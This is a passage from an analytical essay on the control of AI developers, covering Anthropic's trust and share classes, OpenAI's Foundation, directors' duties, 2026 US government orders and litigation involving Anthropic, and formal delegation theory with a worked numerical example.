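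Before that point, a smaller group could direct the same 50.1%. According to Financial Express, each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC. If three of the seven left, any three of the remaining four would form a majority and control most of the general votes in a company with a market value of around $1.5 trillion. If the four split two-two, the deadlock rule would return the decision to the Class A holders.

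Once Class F has gone, Class A holders will elect the three general directors and decide other shareholder matters. The Standard reported that Anthropic's board will also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. An investor who bought most of Class A could then win three of the seven seats, though this would probably take several years. The trust's rights do not depend on Class F, so the investor could not win a fourth seat while the trust kept them. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders have left. He thinks the founders largely run the company today because they can call on the employees against the trust. If control is the right to choose the board, however, the trust already has control and has not needed to use it.

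Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its Class T stock. If the stock went to someone with no commitment to the company's mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit, but the new holder would choose most of the directors, who interpret those provisions.

### OpenAI's Foundation

Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can remove any of them at any time. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm, controlled by the non-profit, to raise money from investors whose returns it capped. The 2025 reorganisation turned the for-profit arm into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns, and the non-profit into the OpenAI Foundation.

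The Foundation started with about 26% of the company's equity, a stake OpenAI then valued at about $130 billion. Microsoft had roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. Microsoft had previously counted its stake at 32.5%, excluding recent funding rounds. The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years.

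If control means the right to appoint the board, the Foundation controls OpenAI completely. Judged only by these percentages, Microsoft would rank slightly ahead of the Foundation, and OpenAI would probably seem to have no controlling shareholder. Microsoft may have a lot of influence as an investor and a supplier of computing power, but its shares do not entitle it to appoint any directors.

The percentages have probably changed since, because OpenAI has raised more money, which shrinks the stake of any shareholder who does not buy part of each new issue. If new investors bought shares amounting to 15% of the enlarged company and the Foundation and Microsoft bought none, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to about 22% and Microsoft's from 27% to about 23%. OpenAI is still a private company, though a listing is possible next year according to Financial Express, so it does not have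 to publish a list of its large shareholders as Anthropic now does. The exact figures do not affect who chooses the board, because the Foundation would appoint every director with 22% just as it did with 26%.

Unlike Anthropic's trust, which has no financial stake, the Foundation has a very large one. Its shares pay for its charitable work, so withholding a profitable model would reduce what it could give away. Its directors are in something like the position of a founder who owns a quarter of the company and chooses the whole board. They do not receive the money, which presumably makes them less eager for it than a founder would be, but as trustees of a charity they have reasons to care about the value of its main asset.

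The Foundation's rights could also change through negotiation. OpenAI settled the 2025 reorganisation with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities there. Fortune quoted a critic of the structure who speculated that OpenAI might ask them to modify the agreement if the structure hindered a listing at a good price. There is no sign so far that the Foundation has given up its right to appoint directors.

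### Directors owe their duties to the company

Lawyers commonly object that appointing directors does not amount to control, because a director owes duties to the company and its shareholders as a whole, not to whoever appointed her. Delaware's Court of Chancery held in Phillips v. Insituform (1987) that directors elected by a special class of shares have no special duty to that class. An Anthropic director would breach her duty if she voted to release a model because the trust told her to, against her own view of what was best for the company. On this argument, the trust cannot control the company through her.

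The objection is right about the law, but it applies mainly to orders, and the right to choose directors gives the trustees control without them. Suppose the trustees think Anthropic is releasing models too quickly and one of their directors disagrees. She should keep voting according to her own judgment. The trustees can replace her with someone who has thought the matter through and already agrees with them. The new director votes for slower releases because he honestly believes in them, so nobody has broken any duty.

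The right to choose directors matters because their legal duties leave room for honest disagreement. A public benefit corporation's directors must balance shareholders' money, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose, but the law does not tell them how much weight to give each. One director might delay a model for three months and another might release it tomorrow, and courts would usually defer to either decision if the director was informed and had no conflict of interest. The people with the power to remove a director could still do so over that decision.

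The objection has some force in narrower cases. The trustees might want something that no honest director could support, such as shutting the company down to punish the founders for a personal quarrel. They could keep changing directors and never find four who would do it lawfully. They might also choose people who changed their minds after seeing the company's internal evidence. A cautious scientist, for example, could decide after six months of briefings from Anthropic's staff that the next model was safe. He might be right, but the trust would have to decide whether to remove him while knowing less than he did.

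Directors elected by a shareholder with majority voting power also owe their duties to the company. Meta's directors, for example, owe theirs to Meta and not to Zuckerberg. If a director's duties are a reason to doubt that the right to appoint the board gives control, they are also a reason to doubt that voting power does. Choosing a decision-maker is still different from making the decision, and a party that can only choose needs time, information and suitable candidates to get the decision it wants.

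### Who chooses the trustees and the Foundation's directors

Ordinary shareholders have money at stake, so they have a reason to pay attention to the directors they elect. Zuckerberg would bear about $135 million of a $1 billion loss at Meta. Anthropic's trustees should lose nothing if Anthropic lost the same amount, because the company's rules aim to keep them financially disinterested.

Supporters see the trustees' lack of a financial stake as the arrangement's main advantage, because a trustee with nothing to gain from a release can ask whether it is dangerous without thinking about her own fortune. A sceptic would reply that she also loses no money by doing nothing. Removing directors would mean a public fight with seven founders, most of the investors and possibly the staff, and only her conscience and reputation would push her into it. A trustee who stays quiet may keep a perfectly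 good reputation. There is no record of the trust removing a director over a model, so it is hard to say which effect is stronger.

Zinner reports that the trust's existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, and that one of its five positions was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus. No shareholder, founder or government official has a vote on who joins. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust.

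The founders learn of the trust's appointments in advance, because the trust must notify the board's nominating and governance committee, and Daniela Amodei sits on it. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee, but it exempts companies where one holder elects most of the board. Advance notice is much weaker than a veto, but the trustees are a small group that renews its own membership every year and has to work with the company, so they may find it easier to pick someone the founders like. With four trustees in office, three must agree to appoint a fifth.

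OpenAI's Foundation has no shareholders, and its directors also elect their own successors. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, though, they are largely the same people as the directors they appoint to the board of OpenAI Group. When the reorganisation closed, nearly all of them sat on both boards, including Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. The main exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Foundation's safety and security committee. State attorneys general made some separation between the two boards a condition of the deal.

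The overlap between the two boards makes the Foundation's control more direct but less useful as a check. The Foundation's directors make up most of the company's board, so they do not need to persuade it of anything, and they have the same information. But if the company's board made a reckless decision, most of the people with the power to remove that board would have made the decision themselves. In November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman and took him back within days, its directors each had only one OpenAI board seat to lose.

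## Control as the legal power to give orders

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched both off for every customer that day. Its founders, trustees and investors had no vote on the order, and they could not lawfully have voted to ignore it. For people who define control as the legal power to give orders, cases like this show that shareholders and directors decide what an AI developer does only until an official with authority under a statute decides otherwise.

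### Why a lawful order comes first

Directors of a Delaware company breach their duty of loyalty if they knowingly make it break the law, even when doing so would be profitable. Suppose Zuckerberg used his majority of Meta's votes to elect directors who had promised to ignore a valid export order. If they kept that promise, they would breach their duty, and the government could prosecute the company. Zuckerberg could not use his votes to cancel the order, only to choose the directors who have to obey it.

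The theory of ownership supports the same conclusion. Hart later added that the law, like contracts, limits an owner's residual control rights. Each government order takes another decision away from the owner. If officials can always issue another order, the owners of an AI developer decide only what the state has not yet decided for them.

Officials cannot always take powers that the law has not given them. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled in Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power, and the owners got their mills back. An official who wants to direct a company generally needs a statute that gives his office the power to do so, and he often has to make certain findings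 before using it. The power is also limited to its subject, so authority over exports does not let him choose a company's chief executive.

Geography also limits the power to give orders, so a developer that sells worldwide is subject to several governments, each with final authority over different decisions. The European Commission can take a Californian company's model off the European market, but it cannot stop the company from training the next one. The US government can make the company cut off its European customers, but it has no power to make the Commission readmit a model that the Commission has withdrawn.

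### Orders, rules, contracts and requests

News reports often say that a government "forced" a developer to do something, a word that may refer to any of five different means.

An order to act requires a particular company to do something it would not otherwise do, such as supply a model to the army without limits on its use. An order to stop requires it to end something or hold it back. Both are statutory directions, because a statute authorises an official to give them and obliges the company to obey.

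A general rule applies to every company of a certain kind, usually from a date lawmakers announce in advance. American states have started to pass such rules on AI safety. Each company works out for itself how to comply, though breaking a rule can lead to an order.

The conditions of a government contract bind a company only if it accepts the contract. The army can insist on its own terms, as any customer can, but the developer can refuse them and lose the sale. The pressure to accept depends on how much the company sells to the government and on whether officials punish a refusal in other ways.

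An official's request has no legal force, but companies often agree to it because they share the official's worry, want his goodwill, or suspect that he could issue an order if they refused.

These forms of government pressure are easiest to tell apart by what happens when a company refuses. A company that refuses an order faces fines, prosecution or a court injunction. One that refuses a contract loses a customer, and the law provides no penalty for refusing a request. In 2026 officials in Washington tried nearly all of these forms of pressure on AI developers, and in one meeting they combined a contract condition with threats to use two others.

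### The main powers

| Power | Who can use it | What they have to find | How a company can fight it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Production Act, priority contracts | The president, who delegates to departments | The contract is necessary or appropriate for national defence, and the company can perform it | A suit in federal court, or a defence if the government sues first |
| US export controls | The Commerce Department | National security or foreign policy calls for a licence | An appeal within the department, and a suit on narrow grounds |
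| US supply-chain exclusion, section 3252 | The Secretary of War and heads of the military departments | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | A suit in a federal district court |
| US supply-chain exclusion, section 4713 | The head of an agency | Any person might sabotage or otherwise manipulate the product, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | A petition to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
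| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate | A case in the EU's General Court |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | The internet regulator and other ministries | The provider has broken the rules and will not correct the breach, or the breach is serious | Administrative review or a lawsuit, with exceptions for matters of state |

The Defense Production Act is the main American statute for ordering a company to produce something. Congress passed it in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. It lets the president make a company accept a contract that he considers necessary for national defence and perform it ahead of its other work. If an AI developer has enough computing power for ten large customers and the army becomes the eleventh under such a contract, the developer must serve the army first. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine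 of up to $10,000 and a year in prison, and the government can ask a court to enforce the contract.

The Act works best for things a company already makes. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier may turn down an order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. An AI developer could argue that a version of its model without usage limits is an item it has never sold, or that the limits are among its regular terms. The government could answer that it wants the same model and that a usage policy is not the kind of term the regulations protect. No court seems to have ruled on this.

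It is unclear whether the president can still compel contracts. Most of the Act's compulsory powers are temporary, and the last extension ran to the end of September 2026. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) shows that the administration was still directing the Act's money in late October, but officials may have been spending funds that Congress had provided earlier. In June, Trump used the Act to raise munitions output, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. He relied on a section that does not expire, but it covers voluntary agreements between firms and the government and does not compel production.

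Export controls have fewer gaps. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends controlled technology abroad, and it can notify a single company in writing that a particular product now needs one. It did this in 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Its rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Congress exempted these decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge agencies in court, so an exporter that disagrees usually complies while it contests the decision.

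Applying the controls to a model on the developer's own machines was new. A customer in Paris who types a question into Claude receives an answer but not the weights, and the department had generally treated such access as a service. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the June directive as an escalation and advised companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

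Supply-chain exclusion lets officials keep a supplier's products out of government systems. Formally, the government is only deciding what to buy, and the supplier does not have to change anything. In practice, a defence contractor may also have to remove the product from its government work. Two statutes provide this power, and a small difference in their wording turned out to matter a great deal. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law, concerns manipulation by "any person".

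In the European Union, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission "request" that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, the maximum would be nearly $1 billion, based on its revenue in the first half of 2026. Before making a request, the Commission can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make the provider's own promises binding. It gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026, so it has had little time to use it.

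Chinese regulators can step in before launch as well as after. Under the 2023 measures, a provider whose public service could sway opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The state can also order companies to act under broader laws. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and the mobilisation law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources in an emergency. Companies can sue over ordinary administrative decisions, but Chinese courts do not hear cases about acts of state in defence or foreign affairs. A developer in China therefore has much less reason than an American one to test whether a request is legally an order.

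The classic example of a legal power to give orders is in Britain's Coal Industry Nationalisation Act 1946, which let the minister give the National Coal Board directions "of a general character" on matters that he thought affected the national interest. He had to consult the Board first, and it then had to carry them out. The Coal Board belonged to the state, but Parliament has since given ministers narrower powers over private firms. In 2022 the government used the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 to direct phone companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese firm Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. No American official has a general power over AI developers like the one the coal minister had over the Board.

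### The Department of War and Anthropic

The longest test of this power in 2026 began as a dispute over contract terms. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every limit on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

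On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Dario Amodei and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and prevent it from working with the department, its partners or other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

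About an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, though departments that depended on it would have up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic.

Trump was instructing his own agencies, which could obey without Anthropic doing anything, whereas Hegseth was trying to cut Anthropic off from private companies. Amazon and Google sell cloud services to the military and computing power to Anthropic, so on a literal reading Hegseth's ban could have taken away the machines that Anthropic trains on. The lost agreement mattered much less, because it was worth at most about $100 million a year, a tiny fraction of the company's revenue.

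On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under both supply-chain statutes. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo justifying the designation, was still negotiating with Amodei the next day. He emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" and attached what appears to have been revised contract language. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's removal from all the department's systems within 180 days.

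Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. In San Francisco, Lin blocked the government's wider measures on 26 March. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* opens by describing a dispute over whether the department or a private company should decide which uses of an AI tool are safe. On 8 April, however, the D.C. Circuit left the section 4713 designation in force while it heard the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they decided that the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war outweighed a limited financial risk to one company. They also expedited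 the case.

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. She also held that Hegseth had gone beyond section 3252. That section lets him keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems, but not out of other agencies, and it does not let him tell contractors to stop unrelated business with the supplier. Hegseth's department conceded that it had made procedural errors. But Lin accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked, so Anthropic won no right to the contract.

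On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Section 4713 concerns any person who might "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read that word to cover a supplier with no bad motive. In his view, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to decline certain tasks. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his worry that a critical defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to guard against threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

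The two rulings rest on different ideas of where Anthropic's control over Claude lies. Lin looked at the period after delivery. She found that Anthropic cannot then see the military's prompts or change or shut down the model, and that the limits in its military usage policy were only contractual. The D.C. Circuit looked at training, when Anthropic can decide what a model will refuse to do, months before giving up all access to it. Katsas has the better account of where a developer's power comes from, but most developers train their models to refuse something, so it doesn't follow that Congress meant to treat every use of that power as a security risk.

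On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The judges had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected them to grant the rehearing, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the government can exclude Claude from military systems and contracts, but Lin's permanent injunction still covers the wider measures (Mondaq, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

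Nine months after the ultimatum, Anthropic had not accepted the clause. Michael told the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", and blamed terms that he said ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His list is longer than the two limits in Lin's order. The interview appears in a reposted article, Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which also cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after talks collapsed.

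### Mythos and Fable

The June order went very differently. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from two Anthropic models, and the ban included the company's own employees. One model was Mythos, which is for finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, among other things. The other was Fable, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public. The company said it had to switch off both models for everyone to be sure of complying, presumably because it had no reliable way to tell which customers were American.

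Neither Anthropic's statement nor the news coverage names the regulation. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the controls, he wrote that the company no longer needed a licence to export the models, so the order was probably a licence requirement. Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that a trusted partner had reported in Fable. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identified the partner as Amazon. Amazon's report led to a change that it could not have won by a shareholder vote, because its stock in Anthropic currently has no votes.

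Anthropic obeyed the order but disagreed with it. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It did not ask a court to suspend the order. On 26 June the department let it restore Mythos to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

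Anthropic had to make promises in return for the lifting of export controls. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick's letter, which said the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable and future models". After ordering the company to stop, Commerce gained a say in models that did not yet exist.

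### GPT-5.6 and the White House accord

In June the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, because of its advanced capabilities. Officials cited no statute, and OpenAI was free to refuse, but it delayed the full public launch and offered the model to a small group of partners the government had vetted. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, and Sam Altman wrote that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

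OpenAI's executives had seen that month what the Commerce Department could do to a rival, so they had reason to expect an order if they refused. The request also suited the government better than an order would have. Officials did not have to make a finding or write down their reasons, and they could leave the end date open. They also did not have to defend themselves in court, since a company that agrees to a request has very little to appeal against.

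The White House accord of 29 September has no legal force either. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the work, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, and said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

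Signing the accord took a day and did not by itself require any company to withdraw or delay a model. Anthropic already had a board committee for safety and risk, and OpenAI's Foundation had a safety committee, so the part of the accord about such committees probably changed little for them. The accord could still gain some force indirectly, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers and might treat a broken public promise as deception. Anthropic signed four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit and continued its litigation against the government.

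### Orders to stop and orders to build

The order to stop worked within hours, while the attempt to make Anthropic change its terms has not worked in nine months. These are only two cases, and they differed in more than the kind of demand. In June, Anthropic stood to lose its best products in every market if it did not satisfy the government. In February, it stood to lose one customer, plus any business Hegseth could scare away before a judge intervened. The government also made only a contract demand in the failed attempt, and never gave the order to act that it had threatened under the Defense Production Act.

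Even so, there are good reasons to expect the pattern to hold. An official can check that a model is off by trying to use it. To check that a company has removed a limit, he would have to test the model on many tasks, and a refusal might come from the limit, from some other part of the training or from a mistake. A few people can switch a model off, while retraining it takes a team of specialists who could work slowly or resign. The law also treats the two differently. Commerce could use a licence requirement straight away, whereas a Defense Production Act order to supply Claude without limits would have raised the unsettled questions about terms of sale.

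Orders to act can work when the company already does what the official wants. In 2025 the US Department of Energy ordered the owner of a Michigan coal plant to keep it open past its planned retirement, and the owner kept it running. The D.C. Circuit later struck down the order, and on 4 December 2026 it refused to reconsider, as Goldberg (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*. The closest equivalent for an AI developer would be an order to keep supplying an existing model. Hegseth tried something like this when he announced that Anthropic would keep serving his department for up to six months while others had to drop it. Anthropic had already offered to help with the changeover.

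Orders to stop are also less precise than they look. Commerce wanted to keep foreigners from using the models, but its order cut off Americans, including organisations that were using Mythos to defend their own networks. Commerce reversed that part first. The order would have had almost no effect on access to a model whose weights are public.

An order to stop is an effective way to make a company want to negotiate. Lutnick got promises about future releases that he might have struggled to obtain by ordering them directly. If officials often use stop orders this way, there will be little practical difference between stopping a company and directing it.

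### Arbitrary orders

Critics of the state's power argue that officials will use it to punish people they dislike, and Anthropic's case is good evidence for this. Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company, and that its whole rationale was a four-page memo written after two of the three measures she reviewed. By August the government's lawyers had backed away from the memo's main claim, that Anthropic might have a back door into Claude. The government had also kept discussing Mythos with Anthropic, which it had portrayed as a saboteur.

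The D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713 makes this worry more pressing. Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Henderson described a choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking designation as a national security threat. The majority also excused the department for skipping the notice and response that the statute requires, reasoning that they would not have changed Hegseth's mind. That reasoning is hard to like because a right to be heard is most useful to a company whose opponent has already decided, and this approach makes such a company the most likely to lose that right.

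In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) makes a similar criticism, arguing that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of "national defense" until the Act became a general tool for steering the economy.

The administration's supporters reply that the alternative is worse. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses. Hegseth made a democratic version of the argument, writing that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, not "unelected tech executives". This has some force, because four of Anthropic's founders can outvote every other shareholder on ordinary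 matters and citizens cannot vote them out.

But the democratic argument supports decisions that officials make under laws, for reasons a court can examine, and gives little support to a ban that an official announces on social media. Lin's ruling left the department free to buy from someone else, which addresses most of Thayer's concern with much less harm. Anthropic itself has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts". Congress has not passed a statute that requires a written finding, sets a time limit and allows a quick appeal. Such a statute would let the government act as quickly as it did with the June order, while making that kind of order harder to use as a punishment.

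### What officials know

A second objection is that officials depend on the companies they direct. In June the government learned of the problem from Amazon, and Lutnick said his department worked closely with Anthropic to analyse Fable before approving it. So the company under orders helped judge whether the order was still needed. If Anthropic's people were right that the jailbreak was trivial, officials had shut down a product used by hundreds of millions of people because they could not tell a minor flaw from a serious one. If the jailbreak was serious, the government was relying for much of its analysis on the firm with the most to lose from a bad result.

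Governments can reduce this dependence by employing people who can test models. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US government helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. The military and its cloud providers evaluate each new version of Claude without Anthropic's supervision. Officials also need far less knowledge to stop a model than to design one.

Inspection helps less when officials want something new. A minister with good testers could order a developer to hold back a model until it passes a particular test. But to order a safer kind of model that nobody has built, the minister would need to know whether it was possible, how long it should take and whether the company's engineers were really trying. Most of the people who could answer those questions would work for the company or its rivals.

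## Control as limiting what a subordinate may do

In June the officials who made Anthropic switch off its models knew less about them than the people who had built them. Most people with power over an AI developer have the same disadvantage, including its directors, who depend on reports from the officers they supervise. A superior who knows less than her subordinate can rule out some options and let him choose freely among the rest, instead of dictating every decision or trusting him with all of them. Economists call the remaining options the delegation set. On this account, a board controls its chief executive if it sets the limits within which he acts, even if he makes every decision himself.

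### The orders a worker accepts

In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951), the economist Herbert Simon compared two kinds of contract. Under a sales contract, the buyer pays for a specific task. Under an employment contract, the worker accepts a wage and lets the employer pick the task later, but only from a range the worker is willing to accept. Simon called this range the "area of acceptance", according to Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). The collection *The Economics of Contracts* (Cambridge University Press, 2002) credits him with the first mathematical model of authority.

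Suppose a company will need either a website or a database next month, but does not yet know which. The one it needs will be worth $100,000 to it, and the other $40,000. If it orders one of them now, it will get $70,000 of value on average. If it hires a programmer and decides next month, it will get $100,000. She hardly minds which one she builds, so she asks for little extra pay to let the company choose later. The right to send her to a war zone would also be worth $5,000 to the company on average, but she would want another $50,000 to agree, so they leave that right out of the contract.

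Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt describe this as a trade-off between flexibility and the risk that the employer will abuse his authority. The Department of War and Anthropic disagreed over much the same trade-off. The department wanted to choose later among all lawful uses of Claude, and Anthropic wanted two of them excluded.

### The best limit on someone who knows more

Bengt Holmström, in his 1977 doctoral thesis and in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984), studied limits on the subordinate instead. He asked which options a superior should leave open to someone who knows more than she does but wants something slightly different. She does not pay him more for better choices, so she can influence them only by limiting his options.

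Suppose a board wants to use the right amount of computing power, θ, for its next training run. θ is measured on a scale from 0, the least that could be right, to 1, the most, and is equally likely to lie anywhere on it. The chief executive learns θ from his engineers, but the board does not. He likes large runs, so he prefers θ + b, where b measures his bias. The board's loss is the square of the difference between the amount he chooses and θ.

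Let b be 0.25. With full freedom, the chief executive always overshoots by 0.25, and the board loses 0.25² = 0.0625. If the board fixes the decision itself, its best choice is 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.0833. With this much bias, the board therefore does better by giving the chief executive full freedom than by guessing.

A cap does better than either. The board forbids anything above 0.75 and lets the chief executive choose freely below it. When θ is less than 0.5, he overshoots by 0.25 as before, and the loss is 0.0625. When θ is more than 0.5, he wants more than the cap allows, so he chooses 0.75, which is the average right answer for θ between 0.5 and 1. The average loss there is 0.5²/12, or 0.0208. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall average is 0.0417, half of what the board would lose by fixing the decision. The cap stops him from choosing the largest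 runs, and the board still benefits from his knowledge when a small run is right.

The same reasoning gives the best cap for any other bias b up to 0.5. A cap at c affects him when θ is above c − b, and the average right answer in those cases is (c − b + 1)/2. The board does best when the cap equals that average, so c = 1 − b. Its average loss is then b² − (4/3)b³.

| Bias | Best cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss under the cap | Loss if the board fixes 0.5 | How often the cap binds |
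|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0833 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 | 0.0833 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 | 0.0833 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 100% |

At b = 0.5 the best cap is 0.5, and the chief executive wants at least that much whatever his engineers tell him. He always chooses 0.5, so his knowledge never affects the decision and the board would do just as well to make it itself. Control by limits is therefore a matter of degree, and a superior should allow a subordinate more discretion the more closely their preferences match.

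A floor does not help against a subordinate who already aims too high, and neither would a ban on everything between 0.4 and 0.6. A chief executive who wanted 0.45 would choose 0.4, and one who wanted 0.55 would choose 0.6. The chief executive would still overshoot by 0.25 on average, and his choices would be less accurate. Such a ban helps only if it lowers the subordinate's choices more than it raises them.

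Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek, in *Optimal Delegation* (2008), found a general condition under which the superior should allow a single decision or an unbroken range, if she allows anything at all. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates it. The condition holds if the following product is a strictly convex function of θ, meaning that its slope keeps rising: the difference between the subordinate's favourite decision at θ and the superior's average favourite over all lower values, multiplied by the probability of those lower values. In the example the product is θ(θ + b − θ/2), or θ²/2 + bθ, which is convex. In other cases she may do better with a gap in the range, and *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) gives conditions under which two separate ranges are best.

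The board also has to judge the chief executive's bias. If it caps him at 0.75 when his bias is only 0.1, it loses 0.0120 on average, compared with 0.0100 if it leaves him alone. In *Delegation without Priors* (2026), the superior knows only the largest bias her subordinate could have, and does not know which values of θ are likely. To guard against the worst case, she should use a partly random rule designed for that largest bias. A bias that changes with the situation is harder to deal with, as when a chief executive might agree with his board about small runs but overreach badly on large ones. *Random Cap* (2026) warns that a cap may not be the best limit then, and that the superior may need a lower bound too.

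### Suppliers, lenders and partners

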